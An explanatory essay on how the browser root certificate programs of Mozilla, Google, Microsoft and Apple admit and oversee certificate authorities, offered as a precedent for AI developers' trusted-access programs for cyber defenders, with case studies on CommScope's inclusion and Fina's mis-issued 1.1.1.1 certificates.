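# Browser root certificate programs as a precedent for deciding who counts as a cyber defender

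## How browser makers came to decide which certificate authorities are trusted

A root certificate program, or root program, is the staff, policies and procedures that a browser or operating system maker uses to decide which organizations its software will trust to vouch for the identity of websites. The four programs that matter worldwide are run by Mozilla, Apple, Microsoft and Google, though no legislature gave these companies the task. Since 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models have taken on a similar task. They decide who counts as a cyber defender through trusted-access programs, which give vetted security workers access to models or functions that the developers refuse to everyone else. Root programs have been admitting and expelling members for about thirty years, and the question is what AI developers can learn from that record.

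### From a bank's website to a root certificate

When a customer visits a bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a public key and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. A criminal who intercepts the connection can substitute a different public key, label it with the bank's name, and read everything the customer sends. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller's *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (2023) therefore treats encryption as the easy part of web security, since two parties can manage it between themselves. Authentication, which ties a key to its rightful holder, needs institutions.

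A certificate is a signed file stating that a given public key belongs to a given website. A certificate authority (CA) is an organization that checks who controls the website and signs the certificate. For the most basic type of certificate, the CA checks only control of the domain name, by sending verification messages to it. Other types add checks on the organization behind the site. Frank Hecker, who led the writing of Mozilla's first formal policy on CAs, explained how signing works in a draft guide for users, *Mozilla Certificate FAQ (Proposed)* (2005). The CA runs the contents of the certificate through a hash function, which reduces any file to a short string, and encrypts that string with its private key. Anyone who has the CA's public key can decrypt the string, compute the hash again and compare the two. A match shows that nobody has altered the file and that the holder of the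 CA's private key signed it.

This moves the problem up a level, because the browser now needs a genuine copy of the CA's public key. The web's solution is a chain, usually of three certificates. On the connection to the bank it works like this:

1. The bank's server sends its own certificate together with an intermediate certificate, by which a root lets another key sign website certificates.
2. The browser compares the domain name in the bank's certificate with the address the customer typed, and checks that the certificate has not expired.
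3. The browser takes the public key from the intermediate certificate and uses it to verify the signature on the bank's certificate.
4. The browser looks in its root store, the list of root certificates that it trusts by default, for the root that signed the intermediate. A root certificate is a CA's self-signed top certificate. If the root is there, the browser uses its public key to verify the signature on the intermediate.
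5. The server proves that it holds the private key matching the bank's certificate, and the encrypted session begins.

The signature and date checks here follow the formal model in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026). CAs use an intermediate for daily signing because the web's rules forbid them to keep their root keys online, as a commenter on the Linux news site LWN pointed out.

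In step four, the browser accepts the root certificate because the browser's maker put it on the list. A root certificate is self-signed, so verifying its signature shows only that the file is intact, and no higher authority vouches for the CA. When a chain leads to a root that is not on the list, the user can get a warning or an error page, and many visitors turn back. Srivastava and colleagues call this the system's only real means of penalizing a bad actor. Users can change the list on their own machines, but nearly everyone relies on the vendor's default because, as Hecker noted, most users do not know what a CA is or lack the information to judge one.

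### Any authority can vouch for any site

None of these checks establishes whether the CA that signed the certificate is the one the bank hired. Even if the bank chose a careful firm in its own country, a browser will accept a certificate for the bank's domain from any other CA whose chain ends in the root store, unless the browser's maker has written a restriction into the software, as Mozilla did for the Turkish government's CA. Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tracing Your Roots* that one compromised root is enough to impersonate nearly every site on the web.

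Most CAs have few customers, but that doesn't limit the damage they could do, because any one of them could impersonate almost any website. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) reports that seven CAs account for 98% of websites. In *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (2026), Milton Mueller, a public-policy scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, puts the number of major issuers at about 200. So the great majority of them together serve only a small share of websites.

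A minor case shows the weakness in practice. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 that Cloudflare had not requested. Cloudflare, a network company, runs a service at that address that millions of devices use to look up websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had entered the addresses incorrectly. To misuse a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a way to intercept the victim's traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had done so.

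The last of those conditions depended on the victim's software. Microsoft's root store included Fina's root, while Apple, Mozilla, Chrome and Android left it out. Programs relying on Microsoft's list could have accepted the certificates, while an iPhone with default settings would have rejected them. Cloudflare could not control either outcome. A website is only as safe as the least reliable CA that each visitor's software trusts, and the website's owner does not choose those CAs.

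### National roots and preloaded roots

In the early 1990s many legal and security experts expected governments to run the root certificate authorities (CAs), as they had run the post, the telegraph and the telephone. X.509, the format that web certificates still use, came from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the intergovernmental body for those networks, which approved the first version in 1988. The format's designers assumed there would be a global directory of people and organizations, run by national telephone companies, with a national CA at the top of each country's branch.

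In 1994, Santosh Chokhani, an American security expert, proposed a national public key infrastructure (a system of keys, certificates and CAs). Mueller uses the plan as the model of a state-centered design. A "top-level national node" could approve or reject the policies of every CA in the country. Below it, one layer of authorities would set policy for particular communities, such as hospitals or state governments, and another would issue certificates to users. Countries could recognize one another's roots by agreement, or a United Nations agency could manage a global root above them all.

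Utah put a smaller version into law in March 1995. A state agency was to act as the root and license private CAs. Legislators in nearly a dozen states proposed bills modeled on Utah's, and Washington, Florida and California passed theirs. Malaysia enacted a similar law.

Netscape, which had turned the university-built Mosaic browser into a commercial product in 1994, wanted people to shop online, but they would not send credit card numbers over an open channel. In 1995 it added an encrypted protocol called SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, to its browser. Shops then needed certificates for their servers, and the browser needed a way to determine which certificates to accept. Navigator 2, released in September 1995, six months after the Utah law, came with root certificates already installed, including those of AT&T, MCI Mail and the cryptography firm RSA. Mueller dates the present arrangement,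 in which browser vendors are the true root authorities, to that release.

Browser makers put little care into their early lists of trusted CAs. Ryan Hurst, who later ran Microsoft's root program, recalls on the blog Unmitigated Risk that management described running the program as the least important part of the job. Hurst found essentially no requirements for members, no contracts with them and no authoritative list of whom to contact. Hurst also says Netscape's only requirement was that the CA's check for $250,000 cleared. These are one person's recollections, written years later, but other evidence from the period fits them. The security researcher Peter Gutmann complained in 2002 that many of the preloaded CAs were completely unknown, appeared moribund or had sold their keys to third parties. Hecker (2004), in *Mozilla CA Certificate Metapolicy (Proposed)*, conceded that Mozilla's earlier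 way of choosing CAs had "lacked transparency". The draft also ruled out fees for inclusion because people would think CAs could buy their way in.

### Why governments lost the role

Mueller attributes the outcome partly to how quickly commercial CAs got started. They were already in business when the American Bar Association issued guidelines for digital signatures in August 1996. VeriSign, which RSA had spun off in April 1995, had sold more than 485,000 website certificates by the end of 2000. Such firms found they needed no special statute because they could allocate risk through click-through contracts with site owners and users.

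Under X.509, national telephone companies were meant to be the gatekeepers, but they were meanwhile losing their monopolies. Web companies adopted the ITU's file format without the hierarchy that went with it. In 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published a version of X.509 that treated government and private CAs equally and let software makers choose which roots to trust.

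From 1993 the Clinton administration promoted key escrow, under which government agencies would hold private keys and use them when they needed access. A May 1996 White House draft tied the regulation of CAs to this plan. This gave opponents of escrow, including much of the industry, a reason to object to government roots as well.

Mueller's account is persuasive about how private firms came to choose the trusted roots before governments did. It explains less well why the US government didn't intervene afterwards, since it had power over browser makers. Export controls led Netscape to ship an international edition with 40-bit keys, which an attacker could break by brute force in about two days. Mueller describes no comparable attempt to dictate which roots came with the software. The question may have seemed less pressing in the United States than it would have elsewhere because the firms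 choosing the roots were American.

Mueller used China, which insists on sovereignty over its part of the internet, to test how far the result departs from national control. In late 2025, his team connected through a server in Beijing to a sample from a list of domains under China's .cn ending and recorded who had issued each certificate. Foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued the dominant share.

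*Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible result in a different way, by examining about 232,000 popular domains from the European Union and the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). American CAs had issued 75.9% of the certificates in the EU group and 77.8% in the BRICS group. Among the BRICS countries, China depended least on foreign CAs, with 23.2% of its certificates issued domestically, compared with 3.5% for Brazil and 0.2% for Russia. The Chinese figure warrants some caution because the paper's totals imply a sample of at most about 3,100 Chinese certificates.

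Both studies measure who issues certificates, not who decides which issuers to trust. Even if a Chinese CA issued every certificate in China, it would still need Google's approval before Chrome accepted its certificates by default.

### Four lists and a common rulebook

A few organizations choose the certificate authorities for many root stores. Ma and colleagues took the 200 most common types of web software in a sample of traffic from a large content network and identified the root store used by 77% of them. Nearly all of these root stores derived from the programs run by Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Mozilla's decisions affect many people who don't use Firefox, because Android, the programming platform NodeJS and the Linux distributions in the study had all copied its list, though some copies lagged by almost two years.

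In 2022, Google became the fourth browser maker to choose which certificate authorities to trust. Until then, Chrome had mostly relied on the operating system's list. From version 105, it began moving to Google's own list on Windows, macOS, ChromeOS, Linux and Android, according to the Chromium project, which develops Chrome's underlying code. Apple's policies prevent this on the iPhone, so Chrome uses Apple's list there.

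The four programs share a set of rules from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on them. Unmitigated Risk describes how the Forum began. While at Microsoft, Hurst brought CAs and root store operators together in Washington to agree on common practices. One CA complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the effort was anticompetitive, and Microsoft's lawyers told Hurst to stop. About a year and a half later, the CAs organized themselves, and the Forum grew out of that.

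The CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws* describe it as a "voluntary gathering" with no corporate status and no regulatory powers over its members or anyone else. Its main product is the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing website certificates. They cover, for example, how a CA must verify control of a domain and protect its private keys, and how quickly it must revoke a faulty certificate. Changing the rules requires separate majorities among the CAs and among the software makers. Website owners have no vote as such and depend on CAs to represent them as customers.

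CAs must follow the rules because the root programs make compliance a condition of membership. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every CA that issues website certificates trusted by Chrome to follow the latest version of the Baseline Requirements. According to Mueller, the industry began to enforce the common rules aggressively after the 2011 break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar, using inclusion in the root stores as leverage.

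Audits provide much of the evidence that a CA follows the rules. A CA publishes a certification practice statement (CPS), which describes how it checks applicants and runs its systems, and an outside auditor examines whether its conduct meets the required criteria. Google requires a complete audit at least every 365 days, with no gap in coverage from when a root's key is created until the key is destroyed or the root is removed from the list. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* also call for yearly evidence of an audit for each root. The CAs pay for these audits, which saves the root programs money but means that auditors are paid by companies that want to pass. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), which announced the policy in force since July, made it a central aim for auditors and outsiders to understand how a CA's systems work, which suggests that Mozilla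 wants more than a yearly audit result.

Each root program decides under its own policy which CAs to include. Ma and colleagues note that the Forum's Baseline Requirements do not settle this. A program can also add rules that the Forum never voted on. From September 2027, for example, Google will generally keep no more than two root certificates per CA, and it is phasing out roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Under Google's policy, no single organization, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. But Google judges each violation case by case, so it alone decides whether a CA that has broken the common rules stays in Chrome. Programs that share the same rules can therefore still differ about a particular CA. Microsoft's list included Fina, for example, while the other three did not.

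## Admitting an applicant in public: Mozilla's inclusion process

Mozilla decides whether to admit new certificate authorities (CAs) through a procedure that anyone can follow and comment on online. An admitted CA can vouch for any website, so Mozilla spends most of the procedure gathering evidence of how the applicant already works.

### Filing the application

Mozilla charges applicants no fee, but a CA must behave like a trusted one for some time before Mozilla trusts it. Mozilla's *Root Store Policy* requires an auditor to witness the creation of the root key, and audits to cover every day of the key's life. The CA must show that it has followed Mozilla's policy and the Baseline Requirements since it created the key. Since July 2026, Mozilla has refused keys that are more than five years old when the CA applies. A CA that wants to issue certificates for websites must also offer automated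 issuance and demonstrate it by renewing test certificates on public sites at least every 30 days.

To apply, the CA enters details of its owners, auditors, policies and root certificates in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which the root programs share. It also files a ticket on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker, for the correspondence about its application. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview* lists the documents an applicant needs, including its certification practice statement (CPS), all its audit reports and a statement of how its inclusion would benefit Mozilla's users. The CA also submits a self-assessment of how its practices meet the rules, completed within the past year. The supporting documents must be public. Mozilla rejects applicants that don't supply the required information within a reasonable time.

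### Checking the file

A representative of Mozilla or another root program then checks that the file is complete and genuine. Mozilla's *CA/Application Verification* describes the checks. An applicant for website trust sets up three test sites, one with a valid certificate, one with an expired one and one with a revoked one, and the reviewer confirms that each responds as it should. The reviewer also confirms that an independent auditor did the latest audit within the past year. If the report came from the applicant rather than the auditor's site, the reviewer looks up the auditor's contact details independently and asks the auditor whether the report is authentic.

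A label on the Bugzilla ticket shows which stage the application has reached, and Mozilla's *CA/Dashboard* groups the tickets by stage. An incomplete application stays in the initial stage until the CA supplies what is missing. Mozilla also instructs the reviewer to deny a request at this stage, before any public discussion, if the reviewer knows of serious misconduct by the CA.

### Six weeks of questions

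The public discussion takes place on a CCADB mailing list, so that an applicant can answer questions once rather than separately for each program that holds such discussions. The CCADB's rules allow at most three discussions at a time. CAs replacing a root already in the database go first, and the rest generally go in the order they become ready. Each discussion lasts six weeks without a pause.

Anyone can ask a question, and the CA must reply promptly on the list. If the CA is new to Mozilla's program, at least two volunteers should review the request and comment, even if only to say that they found nothing of concern. Mozilla encourages CAs in the queue to take part, partly so that they learn what to expect.

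When the discussion ends, the root program that opened it posts a summary of the objections and any questions the CA left unanswered. Mozilla can postpone the next step until the CA has fixed a problem, and can then hold a second round of discussion. Even if the discussion goes well, no root program has to admit the CA.

### The detailed review, the decision and the release

The detailed review takes the most work. A reviewer compares the CPS with the self-assessment and the rules, and reads the audit reports, the CA's earlier incident tickets and public records of the certificates it has issued. Mozilla publishes the findings, and the CA usually gets a chance to correct its documents.

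Mozilla's instructions say that it reviews an applicant's certification practice statement (CPS) during the public discussion, but the review can come later. Ben Wilson, who handles applications for Mozilla's root program, posted the review of the CPS from Atos, a French technology company, on April 1, after the six-week discussion had ended (Wilson, 2023, *ATOS Trustcenter's Root Inclusion Request*). People who commented during the discussion did not have the most thorough analysis of the applicant.

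If Mozilla intends to approve a root, it announces this on its own mailing list and allows seven days for final objections. This stage can go quickly. The discussion of an email-signing root from the CA Cybertrust Japan closed on April 13, 2026. Three days later, Mozilla announced that it intended to approve the root and set an April 23 deadline for objections, according to Ben Wilson's *Approval of Cybertrust Japan SecureSign Root CA16* (2026). Mozilla records its final decision in the Bugzilla ticket. A CA that Mozilla rejects can reapply with a root that fully complies.

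After Mozilla approves a root, its engineers add it to Network Security Services (NSS), the software library that contains the root store, usually in a batch about every three months. The CA tests a trial version, and Firefox starts trusting the root only when a later release includes the updated list. Mozilla will not speed this up for any CA unless there is a serious security concern.

### Grounds for refusal

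Mozilla's basic test is the risk that a CA would pose to typical users of Mozilla's products. *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* expands this test into a published list with three levels.

| Level | Examples | Consequence for an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable behavior | Suspected close ties to a company that distributes spyware; concealing the extent of a problem; repeating errors that the CA said it had fixed | Mozilla should deny the request |
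| Concerning behavior | Using a shell company to hide a relationship; giving a mail drop as an address; hiring auditors with no experience of CAs | Several together may lead to denial |
| Warning signs | Slow or incomplete answers; gaps between audits; taking no part in the CA/Browser Forum | The CA must improve, or Mozilla will deny the request |

Some entries describe kinds of applicants Mozilla had already dealt with. The ban on ties to surveillance companies would cover DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates that Mozilla had rejected. Another entry concerns governments that force people to install a state root certificate, as Kazakhstan's did.

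Kathleen Wilson, also of Mozilla, posted the first version for comment on January 31, 2023, in *DRAFT: Root Inclusion Considerations*. She hoped to make hard decisions "more deterministic" and to turn away bad applicants before they reached public discussion. Under one clause, at the most serious level, Mozilla would refuse a CA regardless of its conduct if it was in a region where it could not use the CCADB, or if it could not contract with a US-based company.

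The next day a commenter, John Han, asked whether this meant the US government could control which CAs Mozilla trusted. Another commenter, Kurt Seifried, assumed it did for companies under US sanctions, and could not think of a trustworthy CA that the clause would wrongly exclude. Han suggested accepting CAs that could contract with either a US or an EU company. Seifried replied that, as far as he knew, all the main users of the CCADB were American, and that real neutrality would also have to include Africa, Asia and South America.

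Kathleen Wilson revised many other entries after the discussion, but the clause is still in the list. The current version refers to the export rules in the contract terms of Salesforce, an American software company. Seifried was probably right that Mozilla had little choice, because accepting European contracts would not release an American organization from American law. But as Han pointed out, a US sanctions decision can keep a CA off a list that people use worldwide, even if nobody has found fault with how the CA works.

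Commenters had more effect on the other criteria. The draft listed as a concern any CA with ties to the government of a country that scored below 50 on an index of internet freedom or of perceived corruption. It also listed any CA whose auditor had not audited another CA in Mozilla's list. Steve Keller, whose message Seifried forwarded, named 20 CAs already in Mozilla's store that seemed to meet at least one of these two criteria. Kathleen Wilson answered that such concerns mattered only when several applied together, and rewrote the text to make this clear. A low country score now counts against a CA only if the CA also cannot show that it has anti-corruption controls. Roman Fischer pointed out that the auditor rule would prevent any new auditor from taking a first client, so the current version accepts new auditors if experienced specialists lead the team.

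Kathleen Wilson also asked whether Mozilla should be concerned about CAs that do not publish independently audited accounts. Jeremy Rowley of the CA DigiCert objected that only small subsidiaries of very large organizations could then run a CA. Dennis Jackson replied that many European companies and even small charities already publish audited accounts. The list did not include the idea.

### CommScope's application

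CommScope, an American maker of network equipment, had long issued certificates for devices such as cable modems and wanted web browsers to trust its certificates too. Its self-assessment dates from April 2022. In the ticket *Add Commscope Root Certificates*, Ben Wilson gave the request a medium priority and asked CommScope to supply missing details about the roots and explain its value to users. The public discussion opened on August 28, 2023, about 16 months after the self-assessment.

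Four days later, a commenter named Andrew Ayer reported that CommScope had mis-issued 10 of its 12 test certificates. The error concerned Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. A log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, which the CA can put in the certificate. CommScope's certificates had an empty field for these timestamps, but the standard requires the field to contain at least one.

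In its reply to Ayer (2023), CommScope called this a technicality that did not affect security. It said that few logs would accept certificates from a CA that no major root program had admitted, so it had decided to leave the timestamps out until Mozilla admitted it. CommScope agreed to revoke and replace the certificates and filed an incident report.

Ayer was more worried about the devices. Equipment such as set-top boxes often runs old software that nobody updates, and in the past this had given CAs a reason to break new rules to keep old devices working. Ayer asked how CommScope would keep the devices up to date, and how it would replace their certificates if it had to revoke many at short notice. CommScope answered that service providers managed most of these devices remotely and updated them occasionally. It said that one large American provider had used its system to install more than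 a million certificates within 24 hours.

Another commenter, Antonios Chariton, questioned whether a system designed for websites suited this business. CommScope (2023) replied that some of its customers' devices had to accept connections from equipment that the customers did not own. The customers could not add a private root to that equipment, so the certificates had to come from a CA that the equipment already trusted.

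The discussion closed on October 10. Ben Wilson noted in the ticket that day that he had not yet thoroughly reviewed CommScope's CPS. He then read it, found both the CPS and the self-assessment acceptable, opened the seven-day period for objections and approved four roots. According to an incident report CommScope later filed, the roots first appeared in NSS on November 16, 2023. They reached users in Firefox 121. About 19 months had passed since the date of the self-assessment.

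The same incident report shows that the review missed a contradiction. CommScope's CPS stated that the company logged its certificates, but between July 2022 and November 2023 it issued 48 without any timestamp. CommScope had told Ayer during the discussion that it was leaving timestamps out, so comparing that answer with the CPS would probably have exposed the contradiction before Mozilla approved the roots. The danger to Firefox users was small because Firefox did not yet trust these certificates.

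In 2023 a commenter asked what value CommScope would add. The company pointed to its experience with device makers and to customers it hoped to serve, though reviewers could not test whether those customers would materialize. CommScope issued its first certificate as a member in February 2024. In late 2025 it decided for business reasons to stop operating as a public CA, and told Mozilla in *Voluntary request for removal of CommScope root CA certificates* that removing its roots would not affect any subscribers. Firefox users had therefore carried the risk of an additional CA that nobody needed by the end of its roughly two years in the program.

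### The queue

Mozilla (2020) counted about 42 CAs in the inclusion process in October 2020. Mozilla (2024) listed 23 requests in February 2024. The number rose to at least 34 by October 2025, going by the stages Mozilla (2025) reported. Ben Wilson (2026), in *March 2026 Mozilla News*, listed 30, including one Mozilla had just approved. The 2020 figure counts CAs and the later ones count requests, so they are only roughly comparable.

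Most of these applications were still in the stages before public discussion. In March 2026, 10 were waiting for the CA to provide data and 15 were at the stage where a root program verifies it. Only one was under discussion, as in February 2024, although the CCADB allows three at once. The six-week public comment period therefore does not seem to be holding up the queue. Mozilla appears to agree, since *June 2025 Mozilla News* (Ben Wilson, 2025) set a goal of speeding up the earlier stages, partly by improving Mozilla's own procedures.

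Mozilla estimates four to six months from submission to a Firefox release for an applicant with the highest priority and faultless paperwork. It allows 6 to 12 weeks for verification, 6 weeks for discussion, and another 6 to 12 weeks for the decision and release. *Prioritization of Root CA Inclusion Requests* (Wilson, 2021) sets out five priority levels, from P1 to P5, and reserves P1 for CAs with a good record that are replacing a root Mozilla already includes. A well-prepared newcomer could reach P2 at best. CommScope was at P3, the level for applicants of average responsiveness that comply with the rules.

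Mozilla assigns the levels using ten factors in order of importance. The first is alignment with the Mozilla Manifesto, the organization's statement of principles for the internet, followed by the CA's compliance history and whether it is replacing an existing root. The quality of the CPS comes eighth. A low priority delays an application, and Mozilla also counts a rank of P4 or P5 as a warning sign, which can lead to refusal if the CA does not improve.

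This order makes sense for protecting users, who gain more from a smooth replacement of an old root than from one more CA. It also favors CAs already in the program. While a newcomer waits, it has to pay for yearly audits but can't yet sell certificates that Firefox accepts. Since July 2026 it has also had to apply before its key is five years old.

### What public review catches, and what it costs

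Public review works best on evidence that outsiders can examine. Ayer needed only CommScope's test certificates to find an error the company had not reported. Seifried used Atos's marketing in the *Public Discussion of Atos CA Inclusion Request* (2023). On February 7, 2023, a week after Kathleen Wilson posted the draft criteria, he pointed out that Atos advertised a service for monitoring threats on the "dark web" and asked whether this counted as surveillance or espionage under the draft.

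The question exposed a weakness in the criteria as well as a possible problem with the applicant. Many security companies monitor criminals online, and Fischer argued that Mozilla should allow this kind of work. But Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, argued that a CA that everyone must trust should have no part in any surveillance, because people disagree about whom it is right to watch. The day after Seifried's message, Kathleen Wilson narrowed the entry on espionage to cover only gathering private information without permission. Mozilla later admitted Atos, whose roots were among the completed requests it listed in February 2024.

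Outsiders can see much less of what happens inside a CA. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require CAs that serve websites to obtain a detailed report on their internal controls and how the auditor tested them. Mozilla expects to use these reports to evaluate applications, among other things, and they should help it find faults that a CPS does not reveal. But it will keep the reports confidential, so the volunteers on the mailing list will not see some of the best evidence.

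The procedure also depends on very few people. In CommScope's case, Ben Wilson opened the ticket, asked for the missing data, closed the public discussion, reviewed the CPS, announced the intention to approve the application, and then approved it. The rules call for two commenters on a new CA but do not require either to read the whole CPS. If nobody with Ayer's skills happens to look at an application, six weeks can pass without anyone testing the applicant's claims.

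Mozilla makes the final decision, however the public discussion goes. Under its policy, it does not have to explain its inclusion decisions and can refuse a CA for reasons that are not on its list. A CA that objects can appeal to the Firefox Technical Leadership Module Committee, which is part of Mozilla's governance. The public record still gives outsiders some leverage, because anyone can compare the objections and the CA's answers with what Mozilla decided.

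## Admitting an applicant in private: Apple, Microsoft and Google

Apple, Microsoft and Google publish rules for applicants, as Mozilla does, but outsiders can see less of how the three companies decide. Google's procedure is the closest to Mozilla's because it includes a public discussion.

### Google: value must exceed risk

In *Announcing the Chrome Root Program* (2020), a message to Mozilla's mailing list, Google engineer Ryan Sleevi explained why Chrome would run its own program. He wrote that Chrome was replacing each operating system's certificate-checking code with its own. Apple and Microsoft enforce some of their limits on CAs through their checking code, so Chrome could have lost those limits if it had kept using their lists without that code.

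Sleevi called Mozilla's program "the gold standard" and said that CAs in Chrome's list would still have to go through public discussion. But Chrome's leaders would settle any disputes, because they were responsible for the safety of Chrome's users. In the same message, Sleevi gave up the title he had held since 2015 as an adviser to Mozilla on CAs, to avoid confusion about who made decisions for each program. Google also planned to give priority to applications that would most improve security. Within an hour, Kathleen Wilson replied that Mozilla should perhaps do the same, and Mozilla introduced its priority levels the next year.

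Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) sets out the current steps. The CA enters its documents in the CCADB, and Google checks that they are complete and meet its minimum requirements. After the public discussion, Google reviews the application in detail and tells the CA the result. The CA must show that its value to the security and privacy of Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Google will not add a CA that doesn't offer a broad service to all browser users.

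Under the policy in force since February 2026, Google measures a CA's value mainly by whether it is actively issuing website certificates, whether those certificates appear across the internet, and whether Chrome relies on them. These criteria work better for judging existing members than newcomers. Chrome cannot rely on a newcomer's certificates until it trusts the newcomer, unless a CA already in the list signs the newcomer's certificate, which requires Google's approval. Other newcomers have to cite their use in other root stores or, like CommScope, customers they hope to win.

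Google does not promise a decision by any date and does not have to justify its decision. If it changes its policy while verifying an application, it sends the application back, and the CA must confirm that it meets the new rules before resubmitting. Google updates the policy about once a year. CAs already on Chrome's list saw a draft of the latest version more than three months before publication, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026).

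### Microsoft: a contract and wide discretion

Microsoft's *New CA application* requires a CA to email a form and join a queue. Microsoft then investigates the company's management, operations and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and checks whether a state owns it. It also reads the CA's CPS and judges whether including the CA would benefit Microsoft's customers. An applicant that passes gets preliminary approval and a deadline for the remaining work, including any missing audits. Finally, the CA must sign a contract, as every member does.

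An applicant to Microsoft can save money by learning whether Microsoft is interested before paying for an audit. Mozilla requires audits from the day the CA creates its root key. For a commercial CA that has barely begun issuing certificates, Microsoft's *Audit requirements* accept a readiness assessment as of a single date, followed by another audit within 90 days of its first certificate.

The published steps do not include a public discussion. Microsoft informs unsuccessful applicants by email and reserves the right to refuse a CA "for any reason or no reason at all". It also keeps wide discretion over members. If Microsoft objects to a certificate, the CA has 24 hours to revoke it or request an exception, and Microsoft alone decides whether to grant one.

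In March 2026 Microsoft was not accepting new CAs, and its notice gave neither a reason nor a reopening date. Existing members could still apply to add roots. Microsoft has nevertheless become more open about its rules, which it has kept since October 2025 on GitHub, a public site that records every change. It also publishes a monthly list of members. In *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*, Goodley (2026) announced another rule, planned for April, that would require members to report all incidents publicly on Bugzilla.

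### Apple: few published criteria

*Position Paper* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) reports that Apple published less about how it chooses CAs than the other large programs did. Apple has since moved its policy to GitHub. Dustin Hollenback, who represents Apple's program, told the CA/Browser Forum in March 2026 that Apple could later publish a more detailed account of its criteria.

Hollenback listed what Apple likes to see for now. A CA should replace multipurpose roots with separate ones for websites, email and so on, and keep the total low. If a CA requests three website roots that look the same, Apple will ask why it needs them all. The CPS should explain how the CA meets the rules. Hollenback had found many in which the CA merely stated that it complied.

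Apple adds approved roots to its software about twice a year, in March and September. It makes its final decisions for the September release by the end of June (Apple, 2026). Hollenback said that one root likely to be approved had recently narrowly missed a window and would have to wait for the next.

Apple also proposed that members get its approval before extending trust to a CA run by another company. A representative of the Greek CA HARICA asked whether Apple would set a deadline for these decisions, such as 30 or 60 days. Hollenback would not commit to one.

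Since 2026, outsiders have been able to see somewhat more of what applicants tell Apple and Microsoft. When a CA enters public discussion, a CCADB report shows which of the four programs the CA has applied to and how it described its value to each. The report does not show how the companies weigh those statements.

The table compares the four programs. Mozilla's waiting time comes from Mozilla's *CA/Application Process*.

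| | Mozilla | Google | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Risk to typical users | Value to users must exceed risk | Benefit to Microsoft's customers | Favors few, single-purpose roots and a clear CPS |
| What outsiders can see | Discussion and detailed findings | Discussion | CCADB report, if the CA enters public discussion | CCADB report, if the CA enters public discussion |
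| Grounds for refusal | Published list with three levels, not exhaustive | Published examples, not exhaustive | Any reason or none | Fuller criteria may follow |
| Timing | Typically up to two years for a new CA | No promised date | Closed to new CAs in March 2026 | Two releases a year |

### How far the lists differ

Purushothaman and colleagues compared the root stores of Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla, Android and Ubuntu Linux, identifying each root by its issuer and serial number. Microsoft's store held 432 roots, compared with 159 for Apple, 158 for Mozilla, 156 for Android and 127 for Ubuntu. The Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla stores together held 503 different roots, of which only 123 were in all three. Microsoft's roots came from 133 organizations, 69 of which had no roots in Apple's or Mozilla's store. Every organization with a root in Apple's store also had one in Microsoft's or Mozilla's.

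Microsoft's list was already the longest several years earlier. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020), in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*, counted 325 roots on Microsoft's list in July 2019 and 149 on Mozilla's that October. Apple's list had 178 in December 2018. Sleevi described Chrome's initial list, proposed in 2020, as a subset of Mozilla's.

These totals exaggerate the difference for someone browsing the web, because the stores also contain roots that software makers trust only for other purposes, such as email. Purushothaman and colleagues also searched Censys, a database of certificates found on the internet, for certificates that the stores accepted. Of about 585,000, almost all were acceptable to all three of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. Microsoft's store alone accepted 26, Apple's alone one, and Mozilla's alone none.

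Hardly anyone, then, needs the additional CAs in Microsoft's list to reach a website. They can still do harm, because any of them can vouch for any site. Removing a CA does not protect everyone at once, because of the outdated copies of Mozilla's list that Ma and colleagues found.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Of the four programs, only Microsoft's trusted Fina, the Croatian CA that issued the certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1. The certificates came from a practice described in Fina's certification practice statement. Since June 2019, the statement had allowed staff to issue test certificates from the live system, whose certificates Windows accepted. It did not specify which addresses staff could enter, according to Perincic in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's incident report on Bugzilla.

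Fina's staff issued the first certificate for 1.1.1.1 on February 18, 2024, and revoked it 33 minutes later. Another, from May 24, 2025, remained valid for more than three months. One certificate named a fictional company called TEST D.D., and most of the domain names in the set did not exist. Fina's internal checks missed the problem because they sampled customers' certificates and left out test certificates. Fina also had yearly external audits, but the clause stayed in its certification practice statement (CPS).

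Fina had recorded the certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs, where Cloudflare could have found them at any time. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates, but it did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Someone posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare then mishandled two reports sent to it directly, and began to investigate only after a message on a public mailing list on September 3.

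Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 UTC that day. About nine hours later, Microsoft told Cloudflare that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

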